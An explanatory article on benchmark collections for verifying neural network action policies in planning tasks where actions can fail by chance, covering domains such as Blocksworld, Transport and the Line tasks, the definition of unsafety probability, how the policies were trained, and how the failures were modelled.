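# Benchmarks for verifying the safety of learned planning policies when actions can fail by chance

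## Planning tasks, learned policies and what it means for a policy to be safe

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions that take a system from a starting situation to a goal, such as stacking blocks correctly or delivering packages to the right addresses. A policy is a function that gives one action for every state of the system. The controller runs a policy without search, by repeatedly observing the current state and taking the action the policy gives for it. A programmer could write the policy for a small task as a table, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The largest of the 26 tasks used in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) has at least 10^45 states. Researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as the policy,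 usually by reinforcement learning, in which the network adapts to rewards and penalties from simulated runs.

Training does not guarantee that a policy is safe. A network may do well in thousands of simulated runs and still fail from a start state that nobody tried, for example by putting one block too many on the table. Verification determines, by proof or exact calculation, whether such a failure can happen or how probable it is. To compare verification methods, researchers need benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, trained policies and safety requirements. A group around Jörg Hoffmann at Saarland University has published such benchmarks for planning since 2022. The safety requirements at first ignored the probability of failure, but those published in 2026 set a limit on it.

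### Variables, labels and operators

A planning task in these benchmarks has a finite set of state variables, each of which takes whole-number values from a bounded interval. One variable might hold a truck's position and another the number of packages on board. A state assigns a value to every variable.

Actions come in two layers. The policy sees only action labels, which are names such as "left" or "load". Behind the labels stand operators, and each operator has three parts:

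- a label;
- a guard, which is a condition on the variables (linear inequalities, joined by "and", "or" and "not") that must hold before the operator can fire;
- a probabilistic update, which is a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1, where each outcome computes the new value of every variable from the old values by a linear expression.

*JANI*, by Budde, Dehnert and colleagues, includes a model small enough to serve as an example throughout the definitions. It has a variable i that runs from 0 to 7 and one operator, with the guard 0 < i < 7. With probability 0.8 the operator raises i by 1, and with probability 0.2 the system goes into a state called "fail", where it stays. The model could represent a vehicle that crosses a bridge step by step and may slip off at each step. We call this operator "advance" and add a second one, "wait", which is always possible and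 changes nothing.

Labels are kept separate from operators so that several operators can share a label and be possible in the same state. If each label belonged to exactly one operator, choosing a label would also fix the probabilities, and chance alone would decide the rest. Suppose the bridge has a second "advance" operator, possible only at i = 3, which fails with probability 0.5 because that plank may be icy. If a policy chooses "advance" at i = 3, either operator could be the one applied, and the model gives no probability for which. This is called non-determinism, meaning that several outcomes are possible and the model assigns them no probabilities. It suits cases where the modeller knows what can happen but has no defensible figure for how often.

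The resulting structure is a Markov decision process, the standard model for systems that combine open (non-deterministic) choices with chance. Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *UMB*, describe it in terms of states, choices and branches. A state offers some choices, and each choice has one or more branches that lead to successor states. Which choice is taken in a state is non-deterministic, and which branch follows is probabilistic. A model therefore has no probability if every choice has only one branch, and no non-determinism if every state has only one choice.

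Separating labels from operators can also reduce the number of actions a network has to choose from. Operators that apply in different states can share a label, so the label's effect depends on the state. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) used only four labels for a sliding-tile puzzle (left, right, up and down), instead of one for every pairing of tile and position, because training often went wrong when the network had many actions to choose from.

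### The network as a policy

The networks are fully connected and feed-forward. The input layer takes one number for each state variable. Each neuron in the hidden layers computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, max(x, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer has one neuron for each action label, and the policy selects the label with the largest output. In the bridge example, the network would have two outputs and would choose "advance" exactly when the first exceeds the second.

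This construction allows the network to select a label with no operator that can be executed in the current state. The run then ends, as Vinzent and colleagues specified in 2022. The common remedy is an applicability filter, which lets the policy choose only among actions that can be executed in the current state. The same network with and without the filter counts as two policies, and one may be safe when the other is not.

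The policy-restricted state space contains the task's states and only those transitions whose operator carries the label that the policy selects in each state. This excludes most of the task's transitions. All statements about a policy's safety refer to this smaller structure. The word "policy" can mislead here, because in textbook usage, as in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a policy resolves every open choice, so that only chance remains. A learned planning policy selects a label but may leave open which operator with that label is applied, so its policy-restricted state space is in general still a Markov decision process.

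### The unsafety probability

Much of the work on verifying neural networks judges a policy one decision at a time, for example by checking whether a robot's network can ever output "forward" when an obstacle stands directly ahead. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and points out that a policy can pass at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because errors build up over a long run and because the policy's own actions affect which states it meets next. The second reason is especially important in planning. For example, putting a fourth block on the table may be harmless in itself but leave no way to continue without adding a fifth. The planning benchmarks therefore concern the safety of whole runs of a policy on a task.

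*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) defines the safety requirement by three components. The start condition describes all states where a run may begin, the unsafety condition describes the states that must not be reached, and the unsafety bound, p_u, is a number between 0 and 1. Both conditions are constraints over the variables rather than lists of states, so a single line such as "at most three blocks on the table" can cover millions of states.

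Non-determinism still has to go before anyone can compute a probability. An adversary is a rule that picks, for every state, one of the operators that the policy's label leaves open. (It is a mathematical device, and the name implies no opponent with aims.) With policy and adversary both fixed, each state has a single distribution over successors, and the system has become a Markov chain. A path is then a sequence of states in which each step follows from the previous one by one outcome of the operator in force. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of those outcomes:

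Pr(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An unsafe path, for this purpose, begins in a state that meets the start condition and stops at the first unsafe state it meets. Stopping there prevents double counting, since every continuation of an unsafe path would otherwise enter the sum again. The unsafety probability of the policy is

max over start states s and adversaries A of the sum of Pr(path), taken over all unsafe paths from s under A.

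The policy is safe if and only if this number is at most p_u.

In the bridge example, a run can start anywhere from i = 1 to i = 6, "fail" is the unsafe state, and the policy always chooses "advance". Without the icy plank, there is one unsafe path from i = 6, with probability 0.2. From i = 1 there are six, because the vehicle can slip at the first step (0.2), at the second (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), and so on up to the sixth. Their probabilities add up to 1 − 0.8^6, or about 0.74. This is the unsafety probability, since i = 1 is the worst start state, so the policy is safe for a bound of 0.8. The icy plank adds a second operator at i = 3. One adversary picks the ordinary step there and the other picks the icy one, which raises the total from i = 1 to 1 − 0.8^5 × 0.5, or about 0.84. The same policy is then unsafe for the same bound, although the icy operator may never be applied in practice.

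The definition is strict in two ways. First, it measures a policy's risk from the worst start state, so the result can be far higher than an average over sampled runs, even if the policy is nearly perfect from every other start state. Second, it sets no time limit. If a policy keeps circling through a stretch of road with a 1% chance of an accident each round, the chance of an accident is about 63% after 100 rounds and 100% over an unlimited run. Some other work on probabilistic verification checks only a fixed number of steps, so the same policy could look acceptable there.

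### Worst-case safety, and safety without success

The older and simpler requirement is worst-case safety, which means that no run possible under the policy reaches an unsafe state, however improbable the run. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) defines it as the absence of any path from a start state to an unsafe state. This is the special case p_u = 0 of the probabilistic requirement. An unsafe path has finitely many steps, each with a probability above zero, so the product of those probabilities is also above zero, and a single such path makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceed the bound of 0.

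Worst-case safety can be checked without knowing how often actions fail, which is an advantage when those rates would be guesses. But it treats a failure rate of 20% the same as one in a billion. On the bridge, every policy that chooses "advance" in even one permitted start state fails the test. The group met the same difficulty in 2022 with Racetrack, a task in which a car must get round a map without hitting a wall. In a well-known version, the road is slippery and actions may have no effect. The researchers left this out because a crash is always possible if every action fails. When no policy can meet the worst-case requirement, a probability bound can still help in choosing between policies. However, probabilistic safety depends on the numbers in the model. If the true chance of slipping is 0.3 and the model uses 0.2, the proof does not cover the real bridge.

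A policy can meet either requirement without accomplishing anything. On the bridge, the policy that always chooses "wait" has an unsafety probability of exactly 0 and never gets across. Putrich and colleagues note that a safe policy may cycle forever, avoiding both goal states and unsafe states, and one of their trained networks came close to doing so. It controlled a delivery truck on a large map with icy roads, and it reached the goal in 0% of simulated runs and an unsafe state in fewer than 1%. The network for a smaller one-way map reached the goal in 91% of runs and an unsafe state in 8%. Hardly anyone would prefer the first network, although its failure rate is lower.

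Putrich and colleagues therefore specify a goal condition as well as the start and unsafety conditions, and report how often each policy reaches the goal. Their definition of an unsafe run also differs slightly, because the run must reach an unsafe state before it reaches a goal state. The 2026 requirement of Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann doesn't include a goal, so success must be measured separately.

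### What a benchmark instance contains

A complete instance for probabilistic verification consists of a model of the task, a start condition, an unsafety condition, a trained policy, and an unsafety bound. The bound is the easiest part to vary. In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues checked the same policies against a range of bounds and also used their algorithm to search for the lowest bound it could prove.

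Unlike ordinary planning benchmarks, these collections include trained policies. General collections of probabilistic models have existed for some time. *The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set*, for example, contains planning tasks, industrial case studies and biological models, with records of how well different programs handle each. Such a model is enough to determine how well the best possible policy could do, but not whether a particular network is safe, and results for two networks on the same task can differ widely. For a task with four blocks, Vinzent and colleagues proved an unsafety probability between 0.37 and 0.41 for a network with 16 neurons per hidden layer, and between 0.17 and 0.19 for one with 64. With a bound of 0.3, the first policy is unsafe and the second is safe. The difficulty of the proof also depends on the network's size and the part of the state space it steers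 into. If every research team trained its own policies, nobody could tell whether a faster result came from a better method or an easier network. In 2022, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann found no established benchmark set that included policies, so they trained their own.

The models are written in JANI, a language that Budde and colleagues proposed in 2017 because nearly every verification program then had its own input format. A JANI file describes automata with variables. The automata's edges have labels, guards and probabilistic outcomes, which correspond closely to the operators above. Because the file lists rules rather than states, a short file can describe a model with 10^45 states. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the first competition comparing such programs, in 2019, used 100 problems from the benchmark set just mentioned and helped make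 JANI a community standard. The network comes in a separate file.

A probabilistic model checker, such as Storm or PRISM, computes the probabilities of reaching given states in a formal model. It typically builds the states and transitions explicitly from the model's description, then solves a system of equations over them. Existing model checkers do not accept a neural network as part of their input, so anyone using them to check a learned neural policy must first rewrite the network as part of the model.

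A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied together. It can answer questions about a whole region of states at once, for instance whether the network selects "advance" in any state with i ≥ 3. The query for this example encodes each neuron as a constraint and adds the constraint that the output for "advance" exceeds all the others. Each ReLU neuron's output is either positive or zero, so a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has up to 2^128 combinations, although the limits on the inputs can rule out many of them. Z3 is a general-purpose SMT solver. Marabou specialises in neural networks, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes its current version. The Saarland group's verifiers use both.

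## The planning domains and the policies supplied with them

The Saarland group's first collection, from 2022, had four domains: Blocksworld, a sliding-tile puzzle, a delivery task called Transport, and Racetrack. A domain is a family of tasks with the same rules, and an instance fixes the details, such as the number of blocks. Vinzent and colleagues took the rules from the planning literature and added unsafety conditions. In Blocksworld and the puzzle, they also added moves that can fail. Later papers dropped Racetrack and added new domains. By 2026 the group was using two overlapping collections, both of which include Blocksworld.

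### Blocksworld, with one instance in full

In Blocksworld, a mechanical hand moves one block at a time until the blocks form a required arrangement. A state is unsafe when more than a fixed number of blocks stand directly on the table. In the 2022 instances, this limit is one less than the total number of blocks, so a state is unsafe only when every block stands directly on the table.

The instance with six blocks has 20 variables, going by the description in the 2022 technical report:

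- the position of each block (6 variables);
- whether each block is clear, meaning that nothing stands on it (6);
- whether the hand is empty (1);
- the number of blocks on the table (1);
- the cost of moving each block, which goes up whenever a move of that block fails (6).

The policy has seven labels, one for each block and one for the table. A label's effect depends on whether the hand is holding a block. If the hand is empty, the label "3" makes it pick up block 3 from the table or from the block underneath. If the hand is holding block 1, the same label makes it put block 1 on top of block 3. The label "table" makes the hand put the block it is holding on the table. Some labels have no effect in some states, because the hand cannot lift a block that has another on top.

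These seven labels cover 72 operators. Each block's label covers five operators that stack another block on it, five that lift it off another block, and one that picks it up from the table, which makes 66 for the six blocks. The table label covers the other six. Each operator also has a second version with the same label for the case where the move fails and the block's cost rises, so the total is 144.

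In a start state, every block must stand either on the table or on a block with a larger number, and the state must not already be unsafe. The first rule allows only one order within each stack, so each arrangement that satisfies it corresponds to a way of dividing the six blocks into groups. There are 203 such divisions. The one with every block on its own is unsafe, which leaves 202 start states.

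Suppose a run starts with block 1 on block 2 and with blocks 2 to 6 on the table, where the limit is five blocks. If the network's largest output is for "1", the hand lifts block 1 and the count stays at five. The network then receives the new values of the variables and selects again. If it selects "3", block 1 goes onto block 3 and the state is still safe. If it selects "table", block 1 becomes the sixth block on the table and the run is unsafe after two moves. Fifteen of the 202 start states have five blocks on the table, and the network must avoid this mistake in all of them and in every similar state it reaches later. In the 2026 version, blocks can also drop onto the table by chance, so even stacking can be risky in such a state.

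### Tiles, packages and a racing car

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board. Each move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the tiles in a required order. The variables are the positions of the tiles and the gap, and the cost of moving each tile. Vinzent and colleagues defined the unsafe states by drawing one tile and one position at random and forbidding the tile from being there. The policy may have to take a detour if the forbidden position lies on the tile's shortest route.

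The puzzle's start condition divides the tiles into groups of three, three and two. Within each group, lower-numbered tiles must be in lower-numbered positions. This allows 9!/(3! × 3! × 2!) = 5,040 placements, and excluding those that are already unsafe leaves 4,900.

In Transport, a truck must take packages along a straight road to the far side of a bridge. The 2022 instance has 15 packages and 10 locations, with the bridge between the last two. The labels are "drive forward", "drive backward", "pick up" and "drop". The variables record only how many packages are at each location and on the truck, so the packages are interchangeable. A state is unsafe if the truck has crossed the bridge with more than one package on board. The truck therefore needs 15 loaded crossings and 14 empty trips back to deliver everything safely.

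Transport has by far the most start states of the four domains. The truck can begin at any of the nine locations before the bridge, and the packages can be spread in any way over those locations and the truck. This gives 9 × 1,307,504 = 11,767,536 start states, which agrees with the technical report's figure of more than 11.7 million. In many of these states the truck is already overloaded, so a policy that has learned to pick up one package at a time can still fail because it never learned to unload.

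In their 2026 paper, Vinzent and colleagues changed the unsafety condition for Transport to dropping a package, which can happen by chance whenever the truck loads more than one. Two results for "Transport" may therefore concern different safety requirements.

Racetrack puts a car on a small map that Barto, Bradtke and Singh published in 1995. A state is unsafe if the car has crashed into a wall, and the start condition is a list of 1,000 randomly chosen states. The model checks for a collision only at the point where each move ends, so a policy could be proved safe even if it drives a fast car across a wall in the middle of a move. Vinzent and colleagues note that JANI could express a check of the entire path, but that this would make the model quite complex. The domain is much smaller than the others, and the 2025 and 2026 collections leave it out.

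### The additions of 2024 and 2025

*Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) changed the safety requirement so that a run ends when it reaches the goal used in training. Under the earlier definition, a policy could count as unsafe because of something that happened after it had finished its task. The paper's benchmark collection also included a Blocksworld instance with four blocks, which is small enough for slower verification methods to handle.

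Jain, Cascioli and colleagues introduced two domains closer to practical applications in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024). The first is an abstract version of a logistics problem at Airbus. Beluga transport planes carry aircraft parts to and from a factory, and the planner has to organise how the parts move between the planes, the factory and the racks that store them in between.

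The second domain, Turtlebot, involves a small robot and uses networks that other researchers had trained. Those researchers had asked only whether the robot would ever decide to drive into a wall directly in front of it. Jain and colleagues asked whether it would ever hit a wall k steps ahead, so a larger k requires reasoning about a longer run. Unlike the whole-number tasks described so far, Turtlebot has real-valued variables and therefore infinitely many states.

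The largest addition came a year later, when Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) introduced One-Way Line and Two-Way Line in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. A truck moves along a row of locations, in one direction in the first domain and in both directions in the second. It can change its speed by one unit at a time, and it can pick up or drop packages only when stopped. The unsafety condition is that the truck has driven past either end of the line. Some variants add a parking action, some make all outcomes certain, and in the others a change of speed may fail or packages may fall off.

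Under the speed rule, a mistake can be irreversible several moves before the truck leaves the line. Suppose each move covers as many locations as the speed just selected. A truck at speed 4 that brakes at every step still covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more locations before it stops. If it is five locations from the end, no policy can keep it on the line.

The 2025 collection also had four control problems common in reinforcement learning, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. These have real-valued variables and no uncertainty about outcomes. In 2026, Putrich and colleagues selected 26 instances from this collection, all with whole-number variables. The table groups those instances by domain, and its sizes are lower bounds on the number of states.

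| Domain | Instances | Smallest instance | Largest instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Way Line | 8 | 10^15 | 10^44 |
| Two-Way Line | 9 | 10^15 | 10^45 |
| Blocksworld (4 and 6 blocks) | 4 | 10^8 | 10^10 |
| Beluga | 3 | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| Transport | 2 | 10^11 | 10^14 |

Seventeen of the 26 instances are variants of driving along a line, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects that one kind of task. The set does not include the 8-puzzle, unlike the other 2026 collection, in which Vinzent and colleagues used the 8-puzzle, Transport, and Blocksworld with four, six and eight blocks. Their main results cover 32 combinations of task, network, and whether an applicability filter was used. Because the two collections differ so much, their success rates cannot be compared directly.

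### Why enumeration fails

The simplest way to verify a policy would be to list every state and check what the policy does there. At a billion states per second, this would take about 12 days for 10^15 states and about 3 × 10^27 years for 10^44. Memory would run out sooner, because storing one byte for each of 10^15 states takes a million gigabytes, and Putrich and colleagues allowed 16 gigabytes per verification run.

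These sizes overstate the problem in one respect, because they include combinations of values that no run can reach. Six blocks can form only 4,051 different sets of stacks, or 7,057 arrangements if one block may be in the hand, but the table gives at least 10^10 states for this task. The difference comes from the cost variables and from impossible combinations, such as a block that counts as clear while another stands on it. A method that follows only the policy's runs never reaches the impossible combinations.

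Even so, the reachable part is usually too large to enumerate. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues wrote a program that ran each policy from every start state and recorded every state that could follow. It finished in less than a second for each Racetrack policy but ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory on all the other instances. Failed moves add to the number of states, because each one raises a cost and so produces a new state even though no block or tile has moved.

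Jain and colleagues had a similar problem in 2025 with value iteration, a standard method that computes a value for every state by repeated updates. They used it to check whether any safe policy existed from a given state, which requires examining more transitions than a single policy takes. With a limit of 12 gigabytes, value iteration almost always ran out of memory while still constructing the state space.

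The argument from size does not apply to Beluga. If its three instances are close to their lower bounds of 10^4, 10^5 and 10^6 states, an ordinary computer can list every state. The instances would then be useful for checking a new verification method against a complete enumeration, but they would be a poor test of how well the method handles large tasks.

### How the policies were trained

The policies come from deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The network has one output Q(s, a) for every label a in the current state s. After each simulated move, training adjusts the output for the chosen action towards

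r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues gave positive rewards for goal states and negative rewards for unsafe ones. For some tasks they also used mild reward shaping, giving smaller rewards for partial success, such as getting one block into its required place. Without such rewards, a network that rarely reaches the goal by accident has little to learn from.

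A policy that maximises this kind of reward may not satisfy an unsafety bound. In the bridge example from the previous section, suppose that crossing gives a reward of 1, slipping gives −1 and waiting forever gives 0, with no discounting or icy plank. Advancing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of slipping before the far side is below one half. From i = 4 the chance is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 0.49, so the best policy advances. From i = 3 it is about 0.59, so the best policy waits. The resulting unsafety probability is 0.49, so the policy would fail a bound of 0.4 even if training had found the best policy. If slipping gave −9 instead, the best policy would wait everywhere and never cross. The size of the penalty determines how much risk the best policy takes, and it has no fixed relation to p_u.

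In 2022, the researchers trained three networks for each task, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. These networks are very small by current standards. With the 20 inputs and seven outputs of the Blocksworld instance above, the smallest has 727 parameters and the largest has 5,959. In 2025, Jain and colleagues tried hidden layers of up to 256 neurons for the line and control tasks.

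The tasks have so few labels because networks with many actions often selected ones that could not be executed. The 8-puzzle has four labels, "left", "right", "up" and "down". If it had a separate action for every tile and every pair of neighbouring positions, there would be 192 actions, and the network would have to learn that at most four are possible in any state. In Blocksworld with six blocks, shared labels reduce 72 actions to seven. Fewer labels also make verification easier because there are fewer outputs to compare.

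Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle each have cost-aware policies, which were trained to take the cost of each move into account, and cost-ignoring policies, which were not. Cost-aware policies are more natural, since a policy should avoid blocks that have proved hard to move. But verifying them was sometimes infeasible, and in those cases Vinzent and colleagues reported results for cost-ignoring policies in 2022. Their results are therefore weighted towards policies that are easier to verify.

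The original networks were trained without an applicability filter. In 2024, Vinzent and Hoffmann added the filter to these same networks to compare verification times with and without it. An 8-puzzle policy with 32 neurons per layer was safe without the filter and unsafe with it. They attribute this to stalling, because without the filter an impossible action ended the run before the policy could reach an unsafe state. Filtering removes this false safety, but it may also lead a network into states that were rare in its training, because no filter kept its training runs going.

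For the line and control tasks of 2025, Jain and colleagues selected the best-performing policy that was not safe. This suits research on testing, because tests can only reveal failures in unsafe policies, but the proportion of unsafe policies in the collection can't be used to estimate how often training produces one. Putrich and colleagues then replaced the poorly performing networks with newly trained ones, keeping those with the highest average reward in simulated runs from 10,000 sampled start states. The policies for the 26 tasks are therefore a mixture of older and newer networks, selected by different criteria.

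The collections also include policies trained to imitate the ordinary neural networks' choices or their scores for each action. In 2024, Jain and colleagues trained tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Putrich and colleagues followed in 2026 with formula neural networks, whose hidden neurons compute "and" and "or" instead of weighted sums. Researchers can therefore compare how hard different kinds of policy are to verify on the same task.

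### What is public

The material is public but spread over several releases. The 2022 tool and experiments are in a single archive on the group's website at Saarland University, and the tool and experiments for the 2024 work on filtering are also public. The code for the 2025 testing work is on Zenodo, a research data repository, and Putrich and colleagues published theirs on GitHub. The code and an extended technical report for the 2026 work on probabilistic safety are on the Saarland group's publications page. The networks from that work are in the format of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, so other researchers can load them without the group's own software.

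Anyone repeating an experiment needs to use the right release, because the same domain name can refer to different safety requirements and the same task can come with different networks. Much of the use of these collections so far has been by the people who built them. Hoffmann is an author of every paper from 2022 to 2026 that introduced or adapted the tasks described here. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) continues the work of a 2025 paper, with Jain as first author, on deciding whether any safe policy exists from a given state. Results from an independent team would show whether the methods work as well on tasks that their developers did not choose.

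## How chance failures are added, and what they change

Planning researchers put chance failures into benchmarks long before anyone tried to verify a neural policy. The International Planning Competition, where research groups run their planning programs on a common set of problems, added a probabilistic track in 2004. Seven groups took part, according to ICAPS, the conference series behind the competition, and the track produced a set of benchmark problems and a language for writing them. The organisers ran each planner several times on every problem, since even the best plan can fail by chance.

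One of the 2004 domains was a Blocksworld in which blocks could slip out of the hand and land on the table. A slip causes a delay, but the planner can pick the block up again. In other domains, a single chance failure can make the goal unreachable.

### Competition domains in which chance can ruin a task

In Exploding Blocksworld, also from the 2004 track, every block carries an explosive. A block may explode when the hand puts it down, destroying whatever is underneath. In the version used at the 2008 competition, the chance is 0.4 if the block lands on the table and 0.1 if it lands on another block. The hand cannot put anything on a destroyed table, so one explosion may make the goal unreachable, which planning researchers call a dead end. After the hand puts three unexploded blocks on the table, the probability that the table is still intact is 0.6³, or about 0.22. Because each block explodes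 at most once, a policy can lower the risk by letting blocks explode above ones the goal doesn't need, but in many instances it can't remove the risk entirely.

In Triangle Tireworld, a car crosses a triangular road map and gets a flat tyre with probability 0.5 on every move. It cannot drive on a flat tyre. The shortest route has no spare tyres, while the longest has one at every stop. A flat tyre on the last move doesn't matter, so a six-move route without spares succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The long route always succeeds. If we count a flat tyre with no spare available as the unsafe state, a policy that takes the short route has an unsafety probability of about 0.97, and one that takes the long route has an unsafety probability of 0.

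Triangle Tireworld comes from Little and Thiébaux (2007), who asked in *Probabilistic Planning vs. Replanning* which problems need a planner that reasons about probabilities. The question arose because a much simpler program, FF-Replan, had won the 2004 track. FF-Replan plans as if the outcome of each action were certain, and makes a new plan whenever something else happens. This works well if every failure can be repaired. In one of Little and Thiébaux's counterexamples, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to bring the ladder back, while climbing down without it has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A replanner chooses to climb down because this takes fewer steps, and it cannot recover from a fatal fall by making a new plan.

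Little and Thiébaux turned this into a criterion for what they called probabilistically interesting problems. Such a problem must have several ways to reach the goal, and at least two of them must start with the same steps and then diverge depending on the chance outcome of the same action. Taking one action must also reduce the chance of ever being able to use another. The Blocksworld with slips fails this last condition, since a planner that has dropped a block can still do everything it could do before.

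The competition measured how often a planner reached the goal, whereas a safety requirement concerns how often a policy reaches an unsafe state. Both involve the probability of reaching a given set of states. In *Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking and Probabilistic Planning*, Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues used this similarity to connect two research communities that had worked largely apart, and built a translation from JANI to do so. Little and Thiébaux's argument also applies to safety. If every failure in a benchmark can be undone, the benchmark does little to test how a policy deals with risk, however high the failure rate.

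### Failures that only add cost

In the 2022 versions of Blocksworld and the tile puzzle, a failed move only raises the cost of moving that block or tile, and the models assign no probability to the failure.

A failed move leaves the blocks where they are, so it cannot directly cause an unsafe state. Even if an adversary makes every move fail, the number of blocks on the table never changes and the run stays safe, though it achieves nothing. Worst-case safety is therefore a reasonable requirement here. It doesn't rule out every policy, and a proof of it holds whether moves fail 10% or 90% of the time.

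Failures can still have an indirect effect, because the costs are variables and a cost-aware network considers them when choosing a move. After three failed attempts to lift block 1, the network might lift block 4 instead and put it on the table, which then holds one block too many. A verifier has to consider such cases, even if three failures in a row are rare. This cannot happen with a cost-ignoring policy, because a failed lift leaves the arrangement of the blocks unchanged and the policy selects the same move again.

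Vinzent and colleagues explained in 2026 that the Blocksworld and puzzle policies were trained in an environment where these failures had definite probabilities, which were replaced with non-determinism only for verification. The replacement did little harm in these two domains because the failures weren't dangerous.

### Failures that are dangerous in themselves

In the 2026 benchmarks, a block that drops onto the table by chance can bring the count over the limit, although much the same event was only a nuisance in the 2004 competition. In the puzzle, a tile may move to a forbidden position by chance. In Transport, a truck that loads more than one package may drop one, which counts as unsafe. Vinzent and colleagues had to invent this failure because the 2022 version of Transport had no probabilities.

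The order of a policy's actions now affects its risk. For example, in the six-block task with a limit of five blocks on the table, block 1 might stand on block 2 while blocks 2 to 6 stand on the table. If the policy lifts block 1 and drops it, there are six blocks on the table and the run is unsafe. If the policy first moves block 3 onto block 1, a drop during that move only returns block 3 to the table. Once block 3 is in place, there are four blocks on the table, so one later drop would not exceed the limit. This example assumes that a dropped block lands on the table and that nothing else changes. Under the 2022 rules, neither order carried any risk from failure.

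In Transport, the trade-off is between risk and speed. A truck that takes 15 packages across the bridge one at a time needs 15 loaded trips and never risks a drop. If the rules allowed it to carry packages in pairs, it would need only eight trips, seven of them with two packages. With a 10% chance of a drop on each of those seven, the probability of losing at least one package would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52. A policy trained mainly for speed might well carry pairs anyway. The 2026 paper doesn't say whether the Transport networks were retrained after the drops were added, so it is unclear whether their training ever discouraged drops.

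### How likely the failures are

The 2026 paper and the 2025 workshop version describe these failures only in words, without giving the probability that a block drops, a tile goes astray or a package falls. The probabilities are in the model files. The code documentation from Saarland University describes separate directories for models, safety properties and networks, so another researcher could change a failure probability and check the same network again.

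The published results allow a good guess for Blocksworld. The verifier collects unsafe paths, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the bound under test. In the workshop paper, Vinzent and colleagues list how many paths the verifier collected for each policy. For six of the Blocksworld policies, the largest set had exactly 29 paths, and in all six cases the verifier showed that the unsafety probability exceeds 0.95.

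A simple pattern would explain the number. Suppose a policy keeps repeating a risky move, and each attempt leads to an unsafe drop with probability p. The unsafe paths then have probabilities p, (1 − p)p, (1 − p)²p and so on, and the first n of them add up to

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1, the probabilities of the first 28 paths add up to 0.948 and those of the first 29 to 0.953, so 29 paths are needed to pass 0.95. A count of 29 is consistent only with p between about 0.098 and 0.101.

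Other results also suggest a failure probability of 0.1. For all four Transport policies, the highest lower bound the verifier proved was 0.1, which a single drop with probability 0.1 would produce. Six of the puzzle policies have the same lower bound. A failure probability of 0.1 is therefore very likely for Blocksworld and plausible for the other two domains, but this value is inferred from the results and is not documented.

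If this is right, the failures are frequent by the standards of real machinery. A warehouse robot that dropped one item in ten would not be kept in use. A high failure rate is convenient in a benchmark because differences between policies show up after a few moves. But the resulting unsafety probabilities, many of them above 0.2, do not indicate the risk of a real system with better hardware.

The 29 paths also suggest that those six policies took the same risk repeatedly, probably by lifting a block and putting it back without making progress. A policy that made the risky move only once would have an unsafety probability near 0.1, but theirs are above 0.95.

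### Failures of control, and why Racetrack had no slippery road

If a hand fails to lift a block, the block stays where it is, but a moving truck whose brakes fail keeps moving. This danger arises in One-Way Line and Two-Way Line, the driving tasks of Jain and colleagues, and on the icy roads in the 2026 tasks of Putrich and colleagues. When a system has momentum, doing nothing is dangerous, and the danger depends on how much room is left.

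Suppose a truck at speed 2 tries to brake on every move, and each attempt fails with probability 0.1, leaving the speed unchanged. Each move covers as many locations as the resulting speed. If the truck starts braking with one location left before the end of the line, a single failure takes it over the edge, so the risk is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. If the policy brakes three locations earlier, with four left, the truck can still stop in time after most combinations of failures, and the risk is about 0.011, which is about 17 times lower.

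Despite this difference, both policies are unsafe in the worst case, because the brakes could fail on every attempt and the run could end beyond the line. Jain and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the failures in their driving tasks, so their analysis has to treat endless brake failure as possible. A moving truck is then safe only if something else intervenes, such as the run ending at a goal state.

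In 2022, the same problem led Vinzent and colleagues to run Racetrack without slipping. On the usual slippery road, any change of speed may fail to take effect, so a car heading for a wall may keep going straight and hit it. Even if the car starts from a standstill, the adversary can let it speed up once and then make every later action fail, so only a policy that never moves would pass.

The requirement would have been useless on the slippery version, because an excellent driver and a reckless one would both have failed it. Suppose a car moves one cell at a time towards a wall four cells ahead and, as before, each attempt to stop fails with probability 0.1. The excellent driver brakes at once and crashes only if four attempts in a row fail, which has probability 0.0001, while the reckless driver doesn't brake and crashes with probability 1.

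Removing the slipping made the verification meaningful, but it also made the task easier than the version of Racetrack that most researchers know. A policy proved safe without slipping may rely on braking at the last possible moment, which is risky when the car can slip. The slipping could have stayed under a limit on the probability of a crash, but the 2026 benchmarks no longer included Racetrack.

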